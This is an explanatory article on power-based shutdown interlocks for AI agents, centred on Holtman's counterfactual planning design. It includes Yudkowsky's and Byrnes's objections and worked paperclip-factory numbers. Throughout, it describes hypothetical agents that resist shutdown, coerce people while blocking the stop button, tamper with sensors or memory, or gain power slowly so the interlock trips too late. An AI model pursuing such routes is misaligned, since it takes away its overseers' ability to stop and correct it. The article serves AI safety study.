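# Power-based shutdown interlocks for AI agents

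## What is a power-based shutdown interlock, and what is it for?

A power-based shutdown interlock automatically stops an AI agent when a measure of the agent's power rises above a limit people set in advance. Power here means, roughly, how much the agent could achieve from its present position. The idea comes from AI safety research. The clearest published design is in Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). Holtman designed it for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving.

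Suppose a company puts such an agent in charge of a paperclip factory and tells it to make as many paperclips as it can. For months the agent orders wire and tunes machines. Then it finds a much better plan. In Holtman's example, the agent could threaten to kill people unless they help it make paperclips, and the threat would work better if the agent first blocked their way to its emergency stop button. If such a plan looks likely to succeed, the number of paperclips the agent expects to make rises sharply, because the plan would give it far more resources than one factory. The interlock compares that number with a limit and stops the agent before it takes any step towards the button. Holtman calls this the lucky case. The agent may also choose a plan that doesn't raise the expected number to the limit, and then the interlock does nothing.

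### The parts of an agent

Holtman uses "agent" to mean an autonomous system that uses sensors and actuators to achieve the goals its programmers gave it. The factory agent's sensors might be cameras and order books, and its actuators might be the machines and the company's bank account. Its goal is expressed as a *reward function*, a rule that scores each step of what happens, such as one point for each box of paperclips. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. To find a good policy, the agent needs a *world model*, which predicts the likely results of an action in a given situation. It can then try out policies inside the model, where mistakes do no harm, and act on the one with the highest expected score.

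Reward arrives at different times, though, so the agent has to weigh a box today against a box next month. It does this with a *discount factor*, usually written as the Greek letter gamma, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward for each step of delay. In an invented example with a factor of 0.9 per day, a factory that makes 100 boxes a day forever is worth 100 + 90 + 81 and so on, which adds up to 1,000 points. A plan to seize everyone else's factories, which yields nothing for ten days and 10,000 boxes a day after that, is worth about 34,900 points. With a factor of 0.5, the factory is worth 200 points and the takeover only about 20, because ten days of halving shrink its reward about a thousandfold. An agent with a low discount factor may therefore have little use for power that takes time to build.

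### The problem it is meant for

Holtman is concerned about an AI agent that correctly predicts the results of its actions, collects all the reward on offer, and does great harm because its reward function left something out. This differs from the well-known worry that an agent will cause a disaster by mispredicting what its actions will do. He expects any goal that people specify for an AGI to be somewhat inaccurate, whether they write it by hand or have a machine learn it from examples. For example, a reward function that gives a point per box of paperclips doesn't account for the neighbours, the law or the river behind the factory. In a weak agent, such an omission is a nuisance that somebody notices and fixes, but a more capable agent can do more damage to the things its reward function leaves out.

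Some researchers also argue that very different reward functions all favour becoming powerful. Stephen Omohundro (2008) used the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that, unless its builders took special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources whatever the danger to others, although nothing in the rules of chess calls for this. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His clearest example is staying in operation. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more to achieve it if it is still running, even if it doesn't value survival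 for its own sake. Resources are also useful for many goals. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* entry lists time, space, matter and free energy, which an agent could turn into extra hardware, backups or protection, whatever its goal.

Philosophers have since examined this argument. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalised it and found at least some truth in it. He doubted that it predicts very much, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, but he thought it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly selected desires would choose, and was sceptical of most of the items on Bostrom's list. The results depend a good deal on how the agent's choices are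 modelled. Resources become useful later, so a model can show how often agents would gather them only if it includes an early choice to do so.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises the objection most relevant to interlocks. Even if power is useful for nearly every goal, we can't infer how much of it an agent will seek. Most people pursue some money, for example, but far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

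An interlock can live with this objection better than most safety proposals can. Its designer doesn't have to forecast how power-seeking AI agents in general will turn out to be, because the interlock measures the one agent it sits in. If the sceptics are right, it will hardly ever trip, and the company has wasted some engineering time. Tarsney's difficulty also shrinks, since the designer of an agent like Holtman's knows that agent's reward function and needn't rank its options for every goal it might have had. (This way out has a price, because a measure tied to one reward function may miss power that would be useful for others.)

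Holtman's interlock also guards against an intelligence explosion, a rapid and unexpected rise in an agent's abilities, in which the agent might start to innovate faster than its overseers can follow. The overseers have a stop button, but they need time to notice a problem, agree that it is one, and press the button. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), quotes a reviewer, Brian Clegg, who thought that Bostrom had given too little attention to ways of cutting the power by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. His objection seems fair if the overseers get a week's warning, but much weaker if they get only a minute or if the agent starts by preventing them from cutting its power.

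Holtman therefore offers the interlock as support for human oversight. It stops the agent when people are least able to stop it themselves, and leaves them to repair the reward function.

### Interlock, penalty, constraint and budget

The word "interlock" comes from machinery. If someone opens the door of a running microwave oven, a switch cuts the supply to the magnetron, which produces the microwaves. Holtman uses the word in the same sense, for a mechanism that stops a machine when certain conditions hold. An interlock is easier to build for an oven than for an AI agent, for two reasons. A cheap switch can detect whether a door is open, but nobody has a switch that detects how much power an agent has. The oven also makes no plans, so unlike an agent, it could not gain from a jammed switch.

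Other safety devices may use the same measure of power in a different way. The devices are easy to confuse, but the two factory plans above, worth 1,000 and 34,900 points, help to distinguish them.

The takeover plan triggers an interlock with a limit of 2,000 points, which stops everything the agent is doing, including making paperclips. In Holtman's design, the agent then does nothing at every later step. He notes that a more advanced version could follow a prepared shutdown routine, which seems wiser for an agent that controls equipment such as a furnace.

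A *penalty* lowers the score of plans that would make the agent powerful. If the penalty takes 30,000 points off the takeover plan, the plan still scores about 4,900, nearly five times as much as the honest factory, so the agent goes ahead with it. Somebody has to set the penalty high enough to outweigh rewards that nobody has thought of yet.

A *constraint* forbids such plans but lets the agent continue operating. If the rule excludes every plan worth more than 2,000 points, the agent drops the takeover and picks the best remaining plan, which could easily be worth 1,990. The advantage is that the factory keeps running. But unless the designers also build in an alarm, nobody learns that a takeover was an option, and the agent goes on searching for plans with the same faulty reward function.

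A *fixed budget* limits how much time or money the agent uses, without measuring its power. The takeover plan needs ten quiet days before it produces results, so a thirty-day limit would not stop it, but would shut down a harmless factory after thirty days. Holtman includes a time limit in his agent as a separate interlock, in case the overseers become incapacitated and nobody is left to press the button.

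The interlock is the bluntest of these devices, and its false alarms are disruptive. If a sudden jump in demand for paperclips pushes the honest plan to 2,100 points, the factory shuts down needlessly. Under a constraint, the same mistake would lose only the difference in value between two plans. But a halt is hard to overlook, and it stops all search for plans until somebody has checked what the agent was doing.

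### What should set it off

Suppose the factory agent works out its takeover plan on Monday night. On Tuesday morning it still holds only one factory and one bank account. An interlock that trips on *present holdings* gives the same reading as on Monday until the extra money or machines arrive, and by then people may no longer be able to stop the agent. However, an auditor can check holdings without examining the agent's internals.

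An interlock that trips on *predicted power* reacts on Monday night, because the forecast changes as soon as the plan exists. This early warning is the reason to use one. Its weakness is that it relies on the accuracy of the model making the forecast, and in Holtman's design that model is the agent's own.

*Test scores* are another possible trigger. An interlock could give a system a very hard physics problem every few minutes and switch it off the first time it answers correctly. But this measures the system's skill and ignores what it has access to. A mediocre agent with a bank's passwords can do more than a brilliant one in a sealed room, even though the brilliant one would score higher.

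All these triggers resemble what Bostrom's 2014 book calls *tripwires*. A tripwire runs diagnostic tests on an AI system, possibly without the system's knowledge, and shuts the system down if it crosses some boundary. *Superintelligence 13*, which summarises the relevant chapter, says the tests may examine behaviour, ability or content. A behavioural tripwire might be a fake internet port that is wired to the off switch and placed where a misbehaving system would try to use it. An ability tripwire regularly tests what the system can do. A content tripwire inspects the system's internal processes, including its plans. An interlock that reads predicted power from the agent's own planning is closest to this last kind.

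Bostrom thought tripwires were useful mainly while a system is still in development. He doubted that they would contain a full-fledged superintelligence, which might find ways around any device people could invent. He also pointed out that much depends on how people respond when a tripwire goes off. Even a tripwire that works perfectly does not make the system safer if impatient managers switch the system back on, or change it just enough to prevent another alarm.

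Another objection, raised in the reading-group notes, is that tripwires and similar controls seem only to stall one dangerous system and do nothing to stop another AI whose makers were less careful. This may be too pessimistic, according to the same notes, since an AI under control might still be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or at least help people reach a more stable situation. An agent with an interlock can help in this way only while it is running below its limit, before the interlock stops it.

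The word "tripwire" has since taken on a different meaning in policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses it for a level of AI capability that triggers *if-then commitments*, which are developers' promises to take certain precautions if their models can do certain things. It suggests pairing tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run, such as having a model guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Crossing this kind of tripwire, as judged by test results, obliges a company to act but doesn't halt a running agent.

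### Russell's definition of power

Holtman took his notion of power from Russell's *Power* (1938), which defines it as the production of intended effects. Russell concluded that power comes in amounts. If two people have similar desires, and one achieves everything the other does and more, that person has more power. But he recognized that if two artists both hope to paint well and get rich, and one succeeds only at painting and the other only at getting rich, there is no way to work out which has more power. The same problem arises when comparing machines with different goals.

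Russell, writing about people and institutions, warned against studying any one form of power by itself. He thought that wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence on opinion turn into one another, as forms of energy do in physics, so whoever has plenty of one can usually get the others. This matters for an interlock because a limit on an agent's bank balance does not constrain an agent that has won over the bank's directors.

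Holtman follows Russell, treating the ability to achieve goals as a general measure of power, whether that ability comes from intelligence, resources or both. Russell's wording is slightly different because it refers to effects that somebody produces, not the ability to produce them. An interlock needs Holtman's version because it has to act while the effects are still only planned.

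## How does Holtman's interlock decide to stop an agent?

Holtman calls his design the SI agent, short for "safety interlock". At every time step, the agent finds the best plan it can, and the interlock compares the reward the agent expects from that plan with the limit. The design also has a stop button and a time limit, which work through the same switch as the power-based interlock.

### The learning world and the planning world

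Holtman describes the agent with two diagrams. One shows the *learning world*, where the agent really acts, which for a deployed agent is our world. At each time step, the agent's sensors report the current state, the agent picks an action, and the world moves to a new state. The agent records each state, the action it took there, and the state that followed. From this record, a machine learning system produces a prediction function, L, which gives the probability of each possible next state for any state and action.

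The *planning world* exists only inside the agent's computer. The agent builds a new one at every time step, starting from the current state, and uses L to project what would follow from different actions. It then acts in the learning world, taking the action that the best policy in this projection specifies for the current state. Finding the best policy usually takes too much computing, so a real agent would use one that does reasonably well.

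L can also be imperfect. Holtman asks only for *reasonable* learning, meaning that after some time L comes close enough to how the learning world actually behaves. How close is enough depends on the application. For example, a designer might require a minimum score on a test that compares L's predictions with real outcomes.

### Projected utility and the rule for stopping

The number that the interlock reads is the *projected utility*, U_p. It is the discounted reward the agent expects to collect in its planning world under its best policy:

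U_p = E(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …)

Here R₀ is the reward for the current step, R₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on, and γ is the discount factor. E is the expected value, an average over all the futures L allows, weighted by their probabilities. The sum restarts at every time step, so a reward five steps away counts for slightly more one step later, when it is four steps away.

The switch is a variable with two values, "go" and "stop", which Holtman calls the agent's operating mode. While the mode is "go", the agent acts on its plan. The mode becomes "stop" if any of these conditions holds:

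- the mode was already "stop";
- somebody has pressed the stop button;
- the agent has run for more than a set number of time steps, T_max;
- U_p exceeds the limit, U_max.

Because of the first condition in the list, the rule never returns the mode to "go" after a stop, so the agent stays off until people restart it. A single high reading is enough to stop it, even if the takeover plan that looked excellent in one time step looks hopeless in the next.

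In the "stop" mode the agent sends no more commands, which Holtman calls performing the Null action. This doesn't undo what is already in motion, so the wire it ordered still arrives, and a machine that needs a signal to switch off keeps running. Holtman's alternative is a prepared shutdown policy, which could cancel orders and bring the machines to rest. Engineers would have to write and test this policy beforehand, because the agent is being stopped on the grounds that nobody trusts its own plans any longer. Neither arrangement is sure to stop a second AI system that the agent has already built.

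### Why the agent doesn't plan around the interlocks

An agent that maximises reward seems to have good reason to disable anything that could stop it from collecting more. Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and colleagues (2015) gave this problem its usual name in *Corrigibility*, where they call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, despite the default incentives for rational agents to resist. They looked for a goal that would make an agent shut down safely when a button is pressed, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press.

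Holtman keeps the agent's goal the same and changes the world in which the agent plans. The interlocks exist in the learning world but not in the planning world. In the planning world, the agent predicts that it will keep making paperclips after somebody presses the stop button, after the time limit passes, and however high U_p rises. Guarding the button there would use resources and gain nothing, so the best policy doesn't include it. The real agent copies its actions from that policy, so it doesn't guard the button either, and it stops when the mode changes.

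Holtman calls an agent like this a *counterfactual planner* because its planning world deliberately differs from the real one, whereas a *factual planner* projects the real world as accurately as it can. To build the SI agent, Holtman reused the planning world of a factual planner without interlocks and added the interlocks only to the learning world, which made the planning world an inaccurate projection of the real one.

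Holtman's simplest counterfactual planner is an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If it plans five steps ahead, it will never begin a project whose rewards come only after the tenth step, however large they are. So its overseers don't need to search its behaviour for long-term schemes, and mistakes in how the reward function values the far future do no immediate harm.

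The SI design removes the agent's *direct incentive* to resist being stopped, which comes from the reward it would lose. In Holtman's formal test, an agent is *indifferent* to a variable in its planning world if U_p stays the same whatever value the variable takes. The agent is guaranteed to be indifferent when the diagram has no chain of cause and effect from the agent's actions through that variable to its reward. Deleting the reward function would make the agent perfectly indifferent, but it would also leave the agent with no reason to make paperclips, so the designer has to cut only the unwanted chains.

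*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a flaw in some schemes for making an AI ignore its shutdown button. These schemes in effect make the AI certain that nobody will ever press the button. The AI then has a perverse reason to frighten its users into pressing it whenever its plans go badly, because if setbacks lead to a press and a press is impossible, it can conclude that setbacks are impossible too. Holtman's design seems to avoid this problem. The SI agent can predict button presses as accurately as it predicts the weather, and its planning world is wrong only about what a press does to the agent. It would therefore gain nothing by linking setbacks to button presses.

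In Holtman's design, programmers write the indifference into the planner. The more recent *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have a similar indifference. These agents would have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so they would never prefer a longer run to a shorter one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for a long or a short time.

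### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent runs a small paperclip factory with a discount factor of 0.9. It makes 10 clips per time step and gets one point for each, so U_p is 10 + 9 + 8.1 + ..., which sums to 100. The interlock doesn't trip because 100 is below the limit of 300.

Now the agent finds a plan to stop production, spend five steps building a much bigger factory, and make 100 clips a step from then on. Making 100 clips a step forever is worth 1,000 points when it starts. The five-step delay multiplies this by 0.9 five times, which leaves about 590. Since 590 is more than 100, the project becomes the agent's best policy. U_p jumps to 590, and the interlock stops the agent before it starts building.

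Suppose instead that the project has only a 40% chance of success and yields nothing if it fails. It is then worth 40% of 590, or about 236. That is still more than the 100 points from ordinary production, so the planner chooses it. The agent goes ahead because 236 is below the limit.

| Chance that the project succeeds | Value of the project | The agent's best plan | U_p | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
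| 10% | 59 | ordinary production | 100 | doesn't trip |
| 40% | 236 | the project | 236 | doesn't trip |
| 60% | 354 | the project | 354 | stops the agent |
| 100% | 590 | the project | 590 | stops the agent |

The planner switches to the project once the chance of success passes about 17%, because 17% of 590 is roughly 100. The interlock trips only above about 51%. Between those figures, the agent starts a project that would make it ten times as productive, and the interlock does not stop it. Lowering the limit to 150 would shrink this range to between 17% and 25%, but it would also shut down a factory whose legitimate output had grown from 10 clips a step to 16.

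The interlock checks again at every step, though, and U_p rises as the reward comes closer. If the agent learns nothing new about its chances, the 40% project is worth about 262 after one step of building, 292 after two and 324 after three, when the interlock trips, two steps before the new factory would open. If the agent finds out after one step that the project is bound to succeed, U_p jumps to about 656 and the interlock trips at once. So in this example the interlock never lets the big factory run, but it doesn't prevent the building work before that, which is harmless if the work is pouring concrete.

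### Coercion, lucky and unlucky

The work on the way there is very harmful in Holtman's coercion example, where the agent threatens to kill people unless they help it make paperclips. This agent has a reason to resist the stop button, even though the button has no effect on it in the planning world, because L also predicts how people behave. People who believe they can switch the agent off are presumably less likely to give in to its threats. Holtman calls this an *indirect incentive*: resisting the stop serves some other part of the plan, even though the stop itself would do the planner no harm.

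The agent has no reason to try to block the button if, in the planning world, the overseers always press it first. Holtman therefore wants the overseers, both people and automated systems, to watch for any attempt to block the button and press it before the attempt succeeds.

If the agent does expect a good chance of winning, whether the interlock stops it depends on the numbers in the factory example. Suppose successful threats would bring in as many paperclips as the big factory, after the same delay. With a 60% chance of success, U_p is 354 and the interlock stops the agent before it acts, which is the lucky case. If the chance is only 40%, U_p is 236 and the agent sets off for the button. In this unlucky case, Holtman says, the agent has become unsafe. The plans that get past the interlock are therefore the ones the agent itself thinks will probably fail. The power-based interlock may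 still trip some steps later, since it runs on the agent's computer and doesn't need the button, but by then the agent may have carried out some of its threats.

The people in the planning world can also cause trouble. The planner bases its strategy on these models of people, which the learning system creates, rather than on the real overseers. Holtman had earlier simulated a related agent that takes new reward functions through an input terminal. The terminal didn't work in the agent's planning world, and the people there ended up physically attacking the agent, which had complex effects on how it behaved in reality. Something similar could happen with a stop button. If the modelled overseers press it and nothing happens, they might try to disconnect the power cable. The planner would then have a reason to protect the cable, which the real overseers may one day need to disconnect.

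Engineers could edit the planning world further if its contents are readable, such as a list of physical objects and their positions. Holtman suggests adding powerful weapons or allies for the modelled people, so that the agent doesn't expect to win a fight. He also suggests leaving out some of the weapons that people really have, so that the agent doesn't prepare for them. He points out that an emergency stop button already works this way when the planning world omits its effect.

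Stronger opponents have a drawback when combined with the power-based interlock. Suppose the edit cuts the chance of successful coercion from 60% to 40%. The agent is less confident but still prefers coercion to honest work, and because U_p has dropped below the limit, the interlock no longer stops it. The edit would help only if it pushed the agent's chance of success below 17%.

### Would a rational agent remove the interlocks anyway?

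Holtman rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent will have an incentive to remove its interlocks because they get in the way of the goals defined by its reward function, though he finds the argument somewhat compelling.

Holtman answers that the objection mixes up two agents. Only the agent in the planning world has the paperclip reward function, and no interlock ever interferes with it. The agent in the learning world just performs the actions that the SI rules prescribe. For anyone who insists on treating it as a rational maximiser too, Holtman offers a reward function that gives it one point whenever it does exactly what the SI rules prescribe and zero otherwise. The agent always maximises this reward, including when it stops.

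Holtman notes that the trick with the second reward function works for any behaviour, so it can't show that the design is safe. It does show that "a rational agent would remove the interlocks" is meaningless unless one specifies which reward the agent maximises and in which world. The design itself is stronger evidence, because no step in the SI agent's computation compares a future with interlocks to one without them.

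Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a harder version of the objection in an online discussion with Holtman. He said it is easy to build a dumb AI that believes 2 + 2 = 5, but he strongly suspected that the AI would start acting as if the answer were 4 once its makers made it much more intelligent. He expected that an AI with an artificial blind spot about its own shutdown would likewise start acting as if the blind spot weren't there, and he asked Holtman which requirement of coherent reasoning he meant to give up.

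Holtman replied that he gives up only an accurate model of the agent's own computing core. He thought this much less severe than bad arithmetic, but accepted that it has side effects. For example, the agent doesn't care what happens to its stop button, so it won't make a special effort to keep the button working. He also thought people would find such an agent fairly easy to predict, because they are used to dealing with people who plan sensibly based on one specific false belief, such as that global warming is a hoax.

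Part of this disagreement is about how people will build such agents. In Holtman's SI agent, more intelligence means better predictions and a better search for policies, neither of which adds the interlocks to the planning world. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that learns its habits of thought from training in safe settings and then has to keep them as it becomes far more capable. Nobody writes that AI's planner by hand, so nothing ensures that it keeps leaving the interlocks out of its planning.

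### Can a learned model leave out "I get turned off"?

The SI agent still learns L from experience, so one might expect it to learn about its own off switch too. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised this problem in the comments on Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning* (2021), a series of AI Alignment Forum posts that presents the same design. Byrnes pictured the agent's world model as a giant network of linked ideas that the agent builds from scratch and keeps revising. If programmers could find the idea "I get turned off", they could delete it or block every inference that passes through it. But he didn't see how they could find it reliably. The agent might reinvent the idea after they deleted it, or piece it together without ever having been turned off. It might even have four unconnected ways of thinking about the same thing, and the programmers would have to find them all.

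Holtman's answer is that programmers don't have to find the stop button in what the agent has learned. They write the outer structure of the planning world by hand, as a chain of states, actions and rewards in which the planner can choose an action at every step, whatever has happened before. The learning system supplies only L, which specifies how one state leads to the next. The agent can learn what the button looks like, where it is and when people are likely to press it, but this doesn't affect the hand-built structure, which lets the planner go on choosing actions after a press.

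Byrnes then asked how this differed from building an off switch and not telling the agent about it. Holtman replied that a reasonably curious agent would eventually find the switch, and the outcome would then depend on whether it started to care. The SI agent stays indifferent even if it knows about the switch.

The design has a weak point where the hand-built structure meets the learned part. L is supposed to predict what follows from the action the *planner* chooses. But L might learn to ignore that action and predict what the agent's real hardware will do, perhaps because the agent has read its own design documents. Holtman gave Byrnes an example in which L mixes the two equally. The direct incentive then returns. Pressing the button would make the real hardware send Null actions, so the planner would predict losing control half the time, and a good deal of reward with it. If L used only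 the hardware's behaviour, the agent would freeze up, presumably because its choices would seem to make no difference.

An agent's past observations alone can't reveal this mistake. In ordinary operation, the recorded action is always the one the hardware chose, so both versions of L fit the record equally well. To tell them apart, engineers can force an action that the agent would never have chosen in a given situation and see which version predicts the result. Random exploration, where the agent occasionally acts at random, provides the same kind of evidence. A preference for simpler prediction functions, which most learning systems have in some form, also helps to choose between the two versions.

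Holtman considered the mistake very unlikely in a high-quality learning system. He reduced Byrnes's difficulty without eliminating it. Searching a huge network for every trace of an idea looks hopeless, but checking that predictions respond to the right input is an ordinary engineering test. This improvement requires an agent that has a separate planner with a human-written structure.

### Other ways to lose an interlock

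An agent with no direct incentive to disable an interlock may still wreck it for an unrelated reason. Holtman's example is the input terminal of a related agent, and it applies equally to a stop button. The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it could use the terminal's metal to make paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a steady supply of scrap and spare parts closer to the factory.

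The agent's own computer needs more protection. Suppose a sensor counts paperclips and sends the count to the computer, where the reward function reads it. The agent can raise its score by making more clips, tampering with the sensor, or writing a huge number straight into the computer's memory, which might also destroy the interlock software. If the number is 10 to the power of 10,000, even a 1% chance of success is enough for the agent to choose that plan. The power-based interlock handles this case well, because the same 1% chance also raises U_p far above any sensible limit. The agent therefore stops as soon as L projects a plausible way to tamper.

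Holtman would rather that the agent didn't choose such plans at all, and adds several other defences:

- A cap on the reward per step, say 5,000 clips, limits what tampering can gain. It also limits U_p, so engineers have to choose the two numbers together. In the small factory above, a cap of 20 clips a step would keep U_p at 200 or less, and an interlock with a limit of 300 could never trip.
- Burglar alarms around the sensor and the computer trigger a penalty. If the penalty is 200 times the most that tampering could ever gain, a plan with a 99% chance of escaping detection isn't worth trying, because the remaining 1% costs twice the maximum gain.
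- A honeypot button offers more reward than tampering could, behind an alarm with a smaller penalty. An agent that has found a way past the alarms should go there first. Pressing the button triggers a further interlock, which is also missing from the planning world, so the agent has no reason to disable it beforehand.

Learning errors can also defeat the design. Holtman imagined an agent that wrongly believes the stop button is wired to explosives under its paperclip factory. The agent will certainly try to keep people away from the button, because in its planning world pressing it destroys the source of its reward. Holtman showed that an agent with a perfect L has no direct incentive to interfere with the button, so the incentive can only come from large and rather specific mistakes in L. He therefore wants the agent to start work with a good L, trained on many earlier observations.

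The last danger Holtman lists is unsafe exploration, where a random action swings a robot arm into the interlock. Reducing random actions would lower this risk, but they also help keep L connected to the right input. Holtman's partial solution is to switch off fully random exploration while something is inside one of the alarm zones.

Holtman doubts that anyone can prove these risks are zero for an agent that works among people, since one can always construct an unlikely story in which it becomes unsafe. He recommends giving any potentially powerful agent several redundant safety mechanisms and layers of oversight, so that a disaster would require all of them to fail at once.

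## Is an agent's expected score a good measure of its power?

Projected utility, U_p, takes almost no extra work to obtain, because a planning agent has already computed it by the time it picks its policy. Engineers can read it without understanding the agent's world model. Holtman allows for learning systems whose planning worlds are almost a black box, where people can make out little beyond the projected sensor readings. U_p is still available in these systems because the reward function needs only those readings.

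U_p also counts every source of success. It would double whether the factory agent doubled its projected output by inventing a better machine, borrowing money for more machines, or persuading a rival factory to work for it. Machine learning researchers usually interpret this number as a measure of intelligence. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) defines intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. U_p is narrower, since it covers one goal in the agent's current setting. This suits an interlock, because closing an agent's bank account reduces what it can do, and therefore its U_p, without making it less intelligent.

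U_p is a forecast, so it also gives early warning. The alternatives can't easily match these advantages. But U_p measures expected reward, which can change without any change in power, or stay much the same while power grows.

### A point has no fixed size

Suppose the programmers of the small factory in the last section, with its discount factor of 0.9 and its limit of 300, decide to award four points per clip instead of one. Every policy's score quadruples, so the same policy still scores highest and the agent behaves as before. But U_p rises from 100 to 400, and the interlock stops a factory that has gained no power. If they award half a point instead, the plan to build a much bigger factory scores 295 rather than 590, which is under the limit.

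Adding a constant causes the same problem. An extra 25 points at every step, whatever happens, raises every policy's expected score by 250, so the agent has no reason to change its plans, but U_p is now 350.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, examine which changes to a reward function leave the best policy alone. One of them, *potential shaping*, gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to a new state s′ as follows:

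new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the agent adds up its discounted reward, the potentials of all the later states cancel out. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that every policy starting from s therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the policies doesn't change. In the extreme case where each state's potential equals the best score available from it, U_p would be zero in every state, however powerful the agent was, and the agent would still act the same way. Nobody could write such a potential function for a real factory, but programmers who reward partial progress may shift U_p less drastically without noticing.

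*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a blog post about how to quantify the pursuit of goals, calls any measure "very questionable" if it changes when someone multiplies all utilities by a positive number or adds a constant. U_p fails this test, which makes it unsuitable for comparing different agents. But an interlock compares one agent with a limit written for that agent, so U_p can still work there as long as designers fix the reward scale first and then express the limit in that scale.

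This gets harder if people change the reward function while the agent is running, as they can through the input terminal on another of Holtman's agents. In his example, the owners want the agent to maximise human happiness and begin by rewarding it for the number of smiling people. Once the agent has found that it can use drugs to make people smile, they stop counting people who are on such drugs. Suppose U_p was 1 million under the first reward function, with a limit of 2 million, and drops to 200,000 under the second. If the owners leave the limit alone, the agent can become ten times as effective before the interlock trips, instead of twice as effective. The owners therefore need to send a new limit with every new reward function.

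Some agents would need this all the time. Holtman mentions designs in which an agent estimates a person's reward function by watching them, and then acts on its latest estimate. Skalse and colleagues point out that if two reward functions lead an expert to behave identically, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. A perfectly rational expert would behave the same way if every reward were doubled, so watching one doesn't reveal the scale of the rewards. U_p could therefore drift as the estimate changes, unless the designers rescale each estimate, for example so that an ordinary day's work is always worth the same number of points.

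### Easy goals and nearly impossible ones

Even on a fixed scale, an agent's expected score can be a poor measure of its power. Suppose two agents can each earn at most one point per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, so that neither can score more than 100. The first earns a point at each step when a certain lamp is lit, and a caretaker nearly always leaves that lamp on. Its U_p is close to 100 even if it controls nothing. The second earns a point for each step in which nobody on Earth has a cold. It runs ten thousand hospitals but estimates only a 2% chance of success, so its U_p is at most 2.

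*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses Brian Barry's distinction between *luck*, the probability of getting what you want without trying, and *decisiveness*, the increase in that probability if you try. On Barry's account, people have more power the more opposition they can overcome. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, but not more powerful. U_p lumps luck and decisiveness together. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* similarly hesitated to attribute a great deal of "optimization power" to someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home all day.

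Since the interlock only compares an agent with its own limit, a low or high starting score needn't matter, but U_p must rise noticeably when the agent gains power. It probably would for the agent with the hospitals. If a plan to seize a few governments raises that agent's chance of success from 2% to 20%, its U_p goes up about tenfold, and a limit of 5 would catch it.

The lamp agent is more worrying. Suppose the caretaker forgets the lamp one time in a hundred, so that U_p is 99. The agent could raise this to almost 100 by taking control of the building, the power station and anybody who might interfere. It has no reason to do anything else, because only the lamp earns it points. U_p would rise by about 1%, as it would if the caretaker bought a timer, so no limit could block the takeover and still allow the timer.

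Subtracting what the agent would get by doing nothing leaves something like Barry's decisiveness, but Lukes and Haglund's criticism of a related view suggests that this could remove power the interlock ought to detect. Keith Dowding, another political theorist, had described capitalists as systematically lucky, because society is arranged so that they get what they want without having to act. Lukes and Haglund replied that capitalists constrain politicians by carrying on their normal business, since a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on what capitalists do. An AI agent could have this kind of power too. If its suppliers and managers have learned to give it whatever it wants, it will score well by doing nothing, and the subtraction will remove that power from the measure. U_p at least includes it. Averaging over many possible goals, as POWER does, is another way to avoid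 depending on a single easy goal.

### Power that pays off late

At a discount factor of γ, a steady reward of r per step is worth r/(1 − γ), so one point per step is worth 10 points if γ is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses this formula to model an agent that can confront the people who might shut it down. In this model, the agent gains little by securing its future reward if γ is small. That is good for safety, but a small γ also makes the interlock less sensitive to distant gains, and the two effects don't always cancel out.

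In the small factory, the much bigger plant is worth 1,000 points on the day it opens. If success is certain, the plan trips the interlock at once only if the opening is at most 11 steps away. But the planner will choose the project even if it has to stop production for 21 steps, so with an opening 12 to 21 steps away, the agent starts building and the interlock trips when 11 steps remain. Each tenfold increase in the plant's value would give only about 22 more steps of warning.

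The problem is worse if the agent can gain power without giving anything up. Suppose it keeps making 10 clips a step while it cultivates the contacts that will let it take over the bigger plant in 60 steps. Discounting shrinks the extra output to less than 2 points, but the planner still chooses this plan because it sacrifices no output. U_p rises from 100 to just under 102. The interlock trips 46 steps later, when the agent has had most of the 60 steps it needed.

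Holtman's agent with a short planning horizon is an extreme case, because its U_p leaves out everything after the last step it plans for. If the agent happens to acquire power that is only useful after that step, U_p doesn't change, and the people in charge don't learn about that power until someone gives the agent a longer horizon.

### The conflict with the cap on reward

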